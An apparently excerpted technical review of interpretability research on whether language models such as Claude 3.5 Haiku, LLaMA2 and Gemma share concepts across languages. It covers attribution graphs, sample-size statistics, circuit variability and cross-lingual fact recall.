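If every prompt in the readable quarter shows sharing and we know nothing about the rest, the true rate of sharing could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. This bound is crude because the one-quarter figure covers all kinds of prompts, not just translated ones. Lindsey and colleagues report sharing in their other multilingual examples too, but they don't say how many they looked at.

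They also say they tried to run validation experiments only after choosing their case studies. This makes the successful swaps more convincing than if they had run swaps on many prompts and published only the ones that worked, but it doesn't make the chosen prompts more typical.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. One good case is enough to refute the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku always processes English, French and Chinese separately, and the antonym prompts and their swaps are a strong counterexample. But an existence proof can't establish how often the model shares processing across languages.

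Another case study in the same paper illustrates the difference between finding something in one prompt and knowing how often it holds in others. Lindsey and colleagues traced a rhyming couplet and found that features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When they looked at more poems, they found such features in only about half. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

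### The arithmetic of small samples

Suppose researchers drew $n$ prompts at random and found sharing on all of them. If the true rate of sharing is $p$, the probability of this result is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
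| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three successes out of three are compatible with a model that shares concepts on little more than a third of prompts. Raising the lower bound on that share to 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

The English, French and Chinese graphs in the antonym study count as one draw, not three, because sharing is a relation between graphs and we can only see it by comparing them. They give one observation, about the antonym of "small", so the lower bound is 5%. Tracing the same question in German and Hindi would add evidence about languages but not about other concepts. Lindsey and colleagues traced three other prompts in several languages, which brings the total to four concepts. If they had chosen the four at random, the lower bound would be 47%.

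Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. If a model finds the opposite of "small" with shared features, it probably finds the opposite of "tall" that way too. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, it is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 60 prompts cover six relations, such as antonyms and capitals, with ten prompts per relation and a correlation of 0.5 between results within a relation. They provide about as much information as 11 independent prompts, so if all 60 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is roughly 76% instead of 95%.

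The overlap scores for translated paragraphs come from a much larger sample, but they measure only whether features are active.

### Why "small" is a favourable case

Finding the antonym of a common adjective is close to the easiest case for both the model and the method. The prompt is only a few words long, so the graph is fairly small and its positions are easy to match across languages. "Small", "petit" and 小 are very common words in languages with a great deal of text online, so the transcoder has had many chances to learn features for them. The answer is only a token or two long, so it needs only one or two attribution graphs, since each graph explains one output token.

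The meanings of the three translations also match unusually closely. "Light" would be a harder case because its opposite can be "heavy" or "dark", and French has separate words for the two senses, "léger" and "clair". A fair test of shared concepts would include words like this, along with rare words, longer answers and languages with less available text, such as Serbian.

### From an execution trace to an algorithm

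An attribution graph for an addition prompt is what Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call an "execution trace" of one sum, not a general method of adding. Anthropic's study of addition shows how much work it takes to go beyond a single sum.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature in the graph responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes features for a sum ending in 5. The graph doesn't show whether the model has a similar feature for every other pair of final digits, because those features would be inactive on this prompt. To find out, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activate each feature. The plots showed a family of these "lookup table" features. They also exposed labelling mistakes. From ordinary text examples alone, the researchers had labelled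 a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5.

Even 10,000 prompts may not reveal the model's algorithm for addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. They suspect that transcoders "shatter" such geometry into many separate features. If so, combining the graphs would produce a long table of sums instead of the compact rule the model uses.

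The equivalent study for antonyms would use a few hundred adjectives in each language. If the model has one general operation for finding opposites, the same antonym features should be active on nearly all the adjectives. Single features may not be that consistent, since Ameisen and colleagues found none that was active on all twelve of their "during" prompts, but a stable group of features might be.

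### Methods for many prompts

One way to generalise is to merge the graphs of related prompts, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues propose automating. Goodfire's replication shows why merging would help. It traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, so a graph for 1745 would presumably contain different features.

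*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs across prompts for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs vary mostly at their periphery, while a core of features recurs. The features that best predict the concept appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is good evidence of a common core, but a high ratio doesn't mean that a feature appears in most graphs. If a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, a feature that appears 21 times as often is still missing from 79% of them.

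A second approach looks for connections that hold on every prompt. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ writes to feature $j$ through the residual stream, whatever the text. With millions of features, many pairs have large virtual weights but are never active together, so the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

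$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a body of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Researchers could calculate TWERA separately for French and Chinese text. Since $V_{ij}$ is the same in both, any difference between the two values would come from how often and how strongly the features are active together.

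The measure leaves out connections that pass through attention, such as the one between "antonym" and "say large". It also handles inhibition badly, which is a problem for the English quotation-mark features.

A third approach is to automate the tracing. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two on open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At two minutes each, graphs for 59 concepts in three languages would take about six hours to compute. Reading them would take much longer. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in one graph is usually clear within one to two hours, so 177 graphs would take at least 177 hours of expert time.

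*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label features and group them into supernodes. The results are useful but still rough. The pipeline does not use each feature's layer and position or the connections between features, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure. It has so far been applied to 15 reference graphs from one model.

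Some questions can be answered without labels. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and searches for structural patterns that predict errors. A study of languages could similarly compare the nodes and edges of the graphs for hundreds of translated prompts directly, and people could label only the surprising ones.

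### How much circuits vary between prompts

Several studies from 2026 suggest that a model often does the same task in different ways, so a few traces may not be enough. However, most of these studies define a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, not between transcoder features.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuit behind each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The sentences followed several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They also found different circuits for different templates on other tasks and in another model. In one case, a circuit taken from another sentence should have made plural verbs more likely but made singular verbs more likely. Wu and colleagues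 conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, so it's useful to test a circuit from one set of prompts on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this with variants of the same task, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. A circuit found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. For some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, but this never happened in arithmetic. A change in the form of a question therefore doesn't always change the mechanism.

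*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation in function. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using a copying task, in which the model repeats a word that followed the same sequence earlier, and changed only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare or only with common words generally helped with both, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs on equally common words also gave different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the discovery method.

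These results are compatible if changing a sentence's words matters less than changing its form. A translation changes both, so a comparison of graphs needs a paraphrase baseline, as the overlap scores do. A match between the graphs for translations of "The opposite of 'small' is" also might not hold for "Which word means the reverse of 'small'?"

The evidence on antonyms is more encouraging. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that only give examples. Across tasks that include antonyms and capitals, an average of 73% of the attention heads that represent the task are the same for both kinds of prompt. These heads also produce the same outputs for both. So models probably use at least some of the same components to find opposites even when the wording changes a lot.

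How much circuits vary between prompts also depends on the unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the median reuse across inputs of the same task is 88.6% for whole components but only 3.9% for neurons. Transcoder features are also fine-grained, so we should expect them to vary more between prompts than attention heads do. The choice of method matters too. Two ways of scoring components give circuits for the same task that overlap by only 0.23, while one of these methods gives circuits for two different tasks that overlap by 0.56.

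### Case studies as a source of hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues defend detailed case studies as a way to find hypotheses, which can then be tested with simpler tools such as linear probes, basic classifiers trained to detect a property from the model's internal state. They expect thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable.

Tracing the antonym prompt was useful because, without the graph, few people would have guessed that the language features are active before the antonym features, or known which features to swap. But the general claim still needs a second study. The patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues are close to what is needed, with 200 pairs of prompts, though they test translation rather than antonyms.

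A test for antonyms could take fairly little work, because researchers wouldn't need to trace a new graph for each swap. They could draw 59 adjectives at random from a list that includes rare and ambiguous ones, and decide in advance which features to swap, how strongly, and what counts as success. They would then run each swap in every language and report every result. If 50 of the 59 adjectives succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 85%, with a lower bound of about 75%. The nine failures might be the most interesting results, particularly if they were mostly rare words or words without a direct translation.

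## Recall of facts in several languages

Recalling facts is a harder test of shared concepts than naming the opposite of "small", which takes one very common word and one general operation. A model can't work out the name of Canada's capital from the meaning of "Canada". It has to learn each fact from text, and many facts are written down in only a few languages. If the model stores facts in a form common to all its languages, it should be able to answer a question in Korean using a fact it learned from German text.

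### One factual question traced in two languages

No published study seems to have traced a factual prompt in several languages with transcoder features and reported how many features the graphs share, so the antonym count of 20 features out of 27 has no counterpart for facts. The tools for such a study exist, and Anthropic has used its open-source library to examine both multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. A natural first step would be to count the features shared by the English and French graphs of the Michael Jordan prompt.

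The closest equivalent traces neurons and attention heads instead of features. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Like the Dallas prompt, this takes two steps, from Faris to the United States, then to Washington. The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian.

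Their method, attribution patching, compares a run that gives the right answer with one that doesn't. Let $f$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, $x_r$ the input that works, $x_c$ the input that fails, and $x_p$ the failing run with one component's activation copied from the working run. The effect of that component is

$$M = \frac{f(x_p) - f(x_c)}{f(x_r) - f(x_c)}$$

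A value of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the preference for the right answer. Sun and colleagues use gradients to estimate this value for every neuron and head, then work backwards from the important ones to whatever drives them.

In the English circuit, neurons for "America" and "capital" lead to "Washington". In the Italian circuit, neurons for "Canada" replace those for "America", and an attention head that attends to the "America" group in English attends to the "Canada" group in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, with multipliers of 10 and −10, the model answered "Washington" in Italian. Across 100 questions, they found a large overlap between the neurons that matter in different languages.

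Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it in Italian. The intervention supports half of this by showing that the model can get from America to Washington on an Italian prompt. But the error came one step earlier, between Faris and America, and the researchers supplied the result of that step themselves. Picking the wrong country also doesn't fully explain the error, because the model should then have answered "Ottawa", the capital of Canada. Either the second step failed too or the model went straight to a familiar Canadian city.

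They also tested the diagnosis by retraining only the 40 attention heads they ranked most important, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. However, retraining what appear to be the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. The model also fails on most of these questions in every language, and its accuracy in English was only 23% before retraining.

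### The stages of recall when the answer is right

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of recall depend on language. It covers XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text one token at a time as Claude does, and mT5, which has one network to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. In the paper, a fact consists of a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris).

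They copied the model's state at the last token of an English prompt into a second prompt, layer by layer, and recorded the answer. The prompts differed in one or more of subject, relation and language, so the answer shows what the copied state contained:

| English prompt that supplies the state | Prompt that receives it | Informative answer | What the copied state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the subject |
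| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (the official language of France is) | París | The relation, but not the language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, in the English spelling | The relation and the language, but not the object |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, answers that carried over only the relation came from earlier layers than answers that also carried over the language. These models therefore seem to determine the relation first, then the answer language, and only then extract the object from the subject. In mT5, the relation and the language appear at about the same layers.

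An English state can direct a lookup on a Spanish subject, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, while the way the model extracts the object is language-specific. For some languages, the English state made the right answer more likely than the prompt's own state did. This is good evidence for exchange, and it extends the antonym-swap result to facts.

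The order of the stages differs from earlier results. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 determines the output language before the concept, but their prompts asked for translations, where the language is a large part of the task. In the French antonym graph, language features are active in the first few layers. This can be consistent with a late effect of language in the patching experiments, because if researchers overwrite the last token's state in an early layer, later attention heads can still read the language from the surrounding words and restore it.

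One measurement by Fierro and colleagues counts against a fully shared mechanism. They looked for the block whose own output first points to the final answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, this was mostly an MLP block in most languages, but mostly an attention block in English. The same subject and relation can apparently lead to the answer through different kinds of component.

All of these experiments use facts that the models answered correctly, so they describe successful recall and can't explain why recall fails. For EuroLLM, 2,332 facts qualified in English and 1,790 in Arabic, but only 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese, which was too few to analyse. Grammar accounts for some of this difference, because the prompts had to end just before the object, and Japanese and Korean sentences normally end with a verb.

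### Right answers that disappear in the last layers

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) studied failures. The researchers wrote questions about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, all ending with "The answer is:" to avoid the problem of word order. They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and the smaller BLOOM-560M in seven. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's.

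The study used the logit lens to see how an answer develops. This method treats the state at a middle layer as if it were the final one and ranks possible next tokens. The study tracked the rank of the correct answer in the language of the question and in English. In LLaMA2, both forms rise in the ranking from about layer 12. Around layer 28, the English form starts to fall while the other keeps rising.

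Wang and colleagues also compared the model's states between languages for the same fact, for facts that share only a relation, and for facts that share neither relation nor object. This gave them a baseline, which the antonym counts lack. Around layer 9, the states for different relations become less similar. From layer 12 in LLaMA2, the states for facts with the same relation but different objects also become less similar, while those for the same fact stay similar until about layer 28. This agrees with the patching result that the relation comes before the object.

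LLaMA2 wrongly gives the capital of Canada in Chinese as 多伦多 ("Toronto"), even though "Ottawa" is visible in English in its middle layers. On average across the wrong answers, the correct answer rises in rank in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtakes it near the final layer. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the model fails mainly when converting the answer to the output language.

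An average curve can't show how many errors follow this pattern, but their attempt to repair the errors gives a rough idea. They used correctly answered facts to fit a linear map for each language that skips from a late layer to the final one. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, so errors fell by a net 16% and 15% or so. A better map might repair more, so conversion errors may make up a larger share than this, but the result gives little support to the claim that they are the main kind.

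In examples from *PolyFact* (2026), the correct answer likewise ranked high in English but low in the target language. After fine-tuning that rewarded consistent answers across languages, the target-language form overtook the English one in the later layers. So training can strengthen this last step, at least in those examples.

### Testing whether knowledge transfers

Behavioural tests use only a model's answers, so researchers can apply them to any model, including large or closed ones. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) built one from 10,000 country-related facts in 13 languages for *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They report that models often state a fact correctly in one language but fail to do so in another.

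Success on such a test is harder to interpret than failure, because a model that names the capital of France in both English and Russian may have learned the fact separately in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within individual languages, a model recalls a fact more reliably the more often it appears in the training text. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times.

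Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tried to exclude facts that a model could have learned separately in more than one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them, and translated each into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia. The method assumes that if a language has no article on a subject, it has little other text on it, which is reasonable on average but will be wrong for some facts.

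The transfer score is how often a model answers a question correctly in the target language when it answers the same question correctly in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0% and GPT-4o 67.0%, while the small open model Olmo 2 7B scored 17.2%. Transfer was much easier between languages that share a script, including between Indonesian and the European languages, even though they are unrelated.

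The effect of script suggests that some of this transfer needs no shared concept. The name "Tobias Meister" has the same spelling in German, French and Indonesian, so a model can link the question to the German text through the letters alone. Korean and Hebrew write the name in a different script, so the model has to connect the two spellings before it can use what it learned.

These scores are from models well over a year old. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ECLeKTic and two tests that depend more on reasoning. They found clear progress over time, but slower progress with model size than the usual scores suggest.

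They also found a flaw in the transfer score, which unreliable recall can lower even when there is no failure to transfer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half of the time in German and half of the time in French, with each attempt independent. The model is equally accurate in both languages, yet the transfer score is only 50%, because half of the correct German answers will be paired with a wrong French one.

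Bajpai and colleagues instead ask each question ten times in every language. If $s_i$ is the fraction of correct answers to question $i$ in the source language and $t_i$ the average fraction in the target languages, they fit a line through the origin:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\min_m \sum_i \left( t_i - m\, s_i \right)^2$$

Their score is the slope $\hat{m}$, which is 1 if the model does equally well in both languages. The transfer score on ECLeKTic rose from 53.5% for the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, to 61% for the 120-billion-parameter version, but the slope stayed near 0.82. The transfer score rose because the larger model was more reliable in the source language. A slope of 0.82 also makes the loss between languages look considerably smaller than a transfer score of 61% does.

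### The capital of Canada in Chinese

Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese, as LLaMA2 did. There are at least three places where the Chinese answer could go wrong:

- **The subject.** The model doesn't connect 加拿大 with what it has learned about Canada.
- **The fact.** It recognises Canada and the request for a capital, but doesn't retrieve Ottawa.
- **The expression.** It retrieves Ottawa but doesn't produce 渥太华, the Chinese name.

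A model is unlikely to fail to recognise a country as well known as Canada, but this does seem to happen with other names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recall facts more often and more consistently when the subject's English name replaces the original name or appears next to it. Better recognition of the subject may not explain the whole gain, because the English name may also make the model rely more on what it learned in English.

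*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) tested the effect of starting a model's written reasoning with the name of the key person or thing in the source language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 2.1 percentage points for questions that cross scripts and 0.5 points for the rest. The larger gain across scripts is consistent with a failure in processing the subject, but it is too small for that failure to explain most errors in those models.

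There is better evidence for failures of retrieval. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the relevant knowledge was in, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%, although a title can reveal the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would. When the prompt included the relevant text, still in the source language, the model answered 94.3% of all questions correctly, so it could nearly always express the answer once it had it. Expressing an answer found in the prompt is easier than expressing one recalled from memory, but this result makes failures of expression an unlikely explanation for most of Gemini's errors.

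*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also points to retrieval failures. Accuracy on ECLeKTic was 38.4% when the model worked in the language of the question and clearly higher when it also tried other languages, so the model already contained at least some of the facts it had failed to recall.

The "Toronto" example is hard to classify. Toronto is a different city, not a bad translation of "Ottawa", so something must have favoured it on the Chinese prompt. Chinese text may mention Canada together with Toronto more often than with Ottawa, and the model may have learned this association separately. The late layers would then be selecting between two retrieved answers, one from a shared memory and one from a Chinese one, and the error would involve both retrieval and expression. Tokenisation could also make 渥太华 harder to produce.

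### What a graph could tell apart

An attribution graph of the Chinese question could separate the three explanations better than a behavioural test can, particularly together with interventions that take features from the English prompt:

| Point of failure | What the Chinese graph should show | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Few or no Canada features at 加拿大 | Adding Canada features |
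| Fact | Canada and capital features, but no Ottawa features | Adding Ottawa features, but not Canada features |
| Expression | Ottawa features with little effect on the score of 渥太华 | Adding output features for 渥太华, but not Ottawa features |

Researchers would have to trace the scores of both 渥太华 (Ottawa) and 多伦多 (Toronto), because a graph of the wrong answer alone might leave out the Ottawa features. If the model did retrieve both cities, tracing the difference between their scores would show which features favoured each one.

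A missing feature is also ambiguous, because the transcoder may have failed to capture something that the model represented. Error nodes with a large influence at 加拿大 would suggest this. If the Ottawa features are missing, the cause could also be an attention head that attended to the wrong position, as Sun and colleagues propose for the Anna Faris question. Detecting that would require attention tracing.

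Rare facts are the most useful for testing transfer, because the model is less likely to have learned them separately in each language. But they are the hardest to trace. A transcoder with millions of features may well have one for Ottawa but is much less likely to have one for a German voice actor. Researchers might therefore get their clearest graphs from common facts, which are the least useful for testing transfer.

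None of the three failures requires the model to have separate concepts for English and Chinese. The two graphs could share every feature for Canada and for capitals and still end in different answers, because one weak step is enough to lose a fact. Suppose that, for facts the model gets right in English, recognition works in Chinese 90% of the time, and retrieval and expression 85% of the time each. The model would then answer correctly in Chinese in

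$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 65\%$$

of cases. These numbers are invented, but the result happens to match the transfer score of Gemini 2.0 Pro. Each step could use shared features in the large majority of cases while a third of the facts failed to transfer. A model could also get every fact right in both languages and share none of the features that retrieve them, if it had learned each fact twice.

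## Models trained on chosen mixtures of languages

The antonym study covers one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect or change its training data. If most of that data was English, the shared features might be English features that the model reuses for French and Chinese, and a model trained on a different mixture of languages might share much less. Other researchers can repeat the traces on open models, but they have to train their own models to vary the mixture.

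### The French antonym graph in Gemma-2-2B

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of their attempts to replicate attribution graphs. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues include a graph of Gemma-2-2B on the French antonym prompt. The method can therefore be run on an open model with the same sentence, and anyone can view the graph and its features online.

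The graph doesn't replicate the multilingual finding because it comes with no analysis of its features, no English or Chinese graph for comparison, and no swap experiment. The Dallas prompt has a better replication. Gemma-2-2B first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The replications generally gave sensible graphs with some uninterpretable parts, but error nodes often made it impossible to trace the important steps.

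The missing comparison should be fairly easy to make. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists free cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia also has an older set of features for Gemma, including one in layer 24, near the end of the model, that is automatically labeled "text in French". This feature could be a counterpart of the French output features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its label doesn't establish that it helps to produce "grand".

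*On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* (2024) examined, without a transcoder, how Gemma 2B, an earlier model, makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, the same attention head writes a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, and a small set of neurons in the last MLP layers reads it. This finding is more specific than a count of shared features, but it concerns one grammar rule in two related languages. Neither Gemma result can show whether sharing depends on English, because nobody varied the training data.

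### Eight models with different amounts of English

Harrasse and colleagues trained eight models on different mixtures of five languages. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the tokens, and the rest was split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. The other four have 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. The researchers later added a 12-layer model trained on no English and equal parts of the other four languages.

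The recipe for the 12-layer models calls for 3.55 billion tokens, which works out at roughly these amounts:

| English share | English tokens | Tokens in each other language |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 billion | 89 million |
| 70% | 2.5 billion | 266 million |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 444 million |
| 20% | 710 million | 710 million |

Because the total number of training tokens is fixed, reducing the share of English increases the amount of text in other languages. If Arabic works badly in the 90% model and better in the balanced one, the cause could be the dominance of English or the shortage of Arabic, which has eight times as many tokens in the balanced model. A model with 3.2 billion tokens of French and 89 million of Arabic would help separate these causes.

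All the models use the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of the five languages, so differences between mixtures can't come from how text is split into tokens. Its vocabulary of 119,547 tokens is large for models of this size. At 768 numbers per token, the table of token vectors has about 92 million parameters, over half the total in the 12-layer model.

The researchers also trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, even for the mostly English models. This removes one source of error discussed earlier, a transcoder trained on little Arabic, but it doesn't help if the model itself was trained on little Arabic. Each 12-layer model's transcoder has about 295,000 features, roughly 1% as many as the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A small transcoder probably splits concepts into fewer features, so some of the sharing across languages might disappear in a larger one.

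As a check, the researchers also used Llama-3.2-1B, a bigger model that they hadn't trained. Its transcoder is even cruder than the others, with about four features for each number in the model's state instead of 32, because a larger transcoder wouldn't fit in GPU memory.

### Multilingual features in the middle layers

Even when 90% of the training data was English, the models predicted Arabic, Chinese, French and German text about as well as could be hoped with so little data in those languages. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn features that transfer between languages. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model with separate mechanisms for Arabic might do equally well.

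The researchers gave each feature a language entropy score, which measures how evenly its activity is spread across the languages, and averaged the scores in each layer. In the 12-layer models, the average is low in the first layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again towards the output. The researchers call this curve "U-shaped", but it is an upside-down U. The pattern holds for all four mixtures, and Llama's middle layers are also more multilingual than its other layers.

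The pattern also holds for the model without English, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This is probably the most useful result in the study. A model that has barely seen English can't be translating French into English in its middle layers, so multilingual features don't require English to dominate or even to be present. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", which is a strong claim to base on one curve from one model. They traced no prompts in that model, so the evidence shows when features are active but not what they do.

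The 4-layer models lack the pattern, since all their layers have similar scores. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum size to show it. Depth is a plausible reason, because a model needs a few layers to turn words into meanings and a few more to turn meanings back into words. But these models are also smaller and learned from different text. A 4-layer model trained on the web mixture would show whether depth is the reason.

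None of this rules out English as a hub in the models that did learn it. To test for one, the researchers took features that contributed to a correct answer and compared what each feature writes with the model's output vectors for particular words. If $d$ is the feature's decoder vector and $W_U[:,t]$ the output vector for token $t$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t) = \frac{d}{\|d\|} \cdot W_U[:,t]$$

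They ranked the whole vocabulary by this similarity and compared the ranks of the right answer in the prompt's language and its English equivalent. The two ranks were similar throughout the network in every mixture. This counts against the view that the models "think in English", which earlier studies of open models had suggested. But the test only covers direct effects on the output. A middle-layer feature may work mostly through later features, and those indirect effects could favour English without changing the similarity.

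### The prompts they traced

The researchers also made attribution graphs, with the library that Hanna and colleagues released. The main examples were these:

| Prompt | What comes next | Features in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| "It was a piece" | A preposition | Mostly language-specific |
| "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") | A preposition | Mostly language-specific |
| "I prefer drinking tea to drinking" | A noun | Multilingual, in the 90% model |
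| "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" | A noun | Multilingual, in the 20% model |
| "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" | A day | Multilingual, in all mixtures |
| The opposite of "men" is " | An antonym | Multilingual, in all mixtures |

The two prepositions matter because the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain nothing like them. It makes sense that a model would handle them separately in each language. French "de", for example, can mean "of" or "from", so there is no single concept to share. Small words like these make up a large part of ordinary text, so a model could share its features for tea and seasons across languages and still choose many of its next words with language-specific features.

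In some graphs, the first layer already links words with the same meaning in different languages when each word is a single token. In the balanced model, Arabic features also connect "qalb" ("heart") with an older sense of change or transformation, which Harrasse and colleagues describe as the model recovering etymology. Spelling could also explain this connection. Arabic normally omits short vowels, so the words for "heart" and "turning over" are both written قلب, and a feature for that spelling would be active on both.

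The researchers grouped the features by hand, using machine-written descriptions and the texts that activate each feature most, then checked the groups with interventions. They generally kept the features that account for 80% of the influence on the answer. They report a threshold for edges of 95% in the main text but 85% in an appendix, and they pruned one set of graphs, for the seasons prompt, at 50%. That set leaves out a great deal, so it is better for showing which features are strongest than for judging how much two languages have in common.

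The prompts traced on Llama were translation prompts, such as "English: Flower, Français:", and the open-ended "The best dish is", which the model completes with a food suited to the language. Language-specific features again came first, followed by shared features and then more language-specific ones.

### Changing the language near the output

A few features in the last layers seem to set the output language. Each is active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language. The tokens where it is inactive are mostly at the start of a text, where the first word or two could still be French, English or German. In the graphs, these late features receive input directly from early features and the token vectors, so information about the language can bypass the shared features in the middle layers.

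This differs a little from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which early features for a French quotation mark carry the information about language. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features on their own antonym prompt, which also ends in a quotation mark, but not consistently on other prompts. The early route in the Haiku graphs may therefore be partly due to the prompt's punctuation.

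The researchers tested the late features by setting those of one language to zero and adding those of another, with activations taken from the translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking of possible next tokens, but it usually didn't reach the top unless they also changed other features or searched for the best strength. Their conclusion says that such interventions can "reliably shift" the output language, which is fair only if "shift" means improving the word's rank rather than changing the model's answer. Without a success rate over many prompts, it's hard to say how much of the choice of language these features control.

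Dominant languages had fewer of these high-frequency features than other languages, both in Llama and in the models trained from scratch. This fits the idea from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that English is a default output language, since a model needs fewer features to select a default.

### Why Arabic does worse

The models answer better in some languages than in others, which is unexpected if the middle layers are shared. The researchers looked at two prompts to find out why.

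In the first example, the model has to give the antonym of "men". When a model answers correctly, its graph contains an active group of features labelled "Men&Women". This group is missing from the 90% model's Arabic graph but appears once English falls to 50%. The failing models tend to repeat "men", so Harrasse and colleagues describe a competition between a reasoning circuit and a copying circuit. When they strengthened the reasoning circuit and weakened the copying circuit, the models answered correctly on every failed example they tried.

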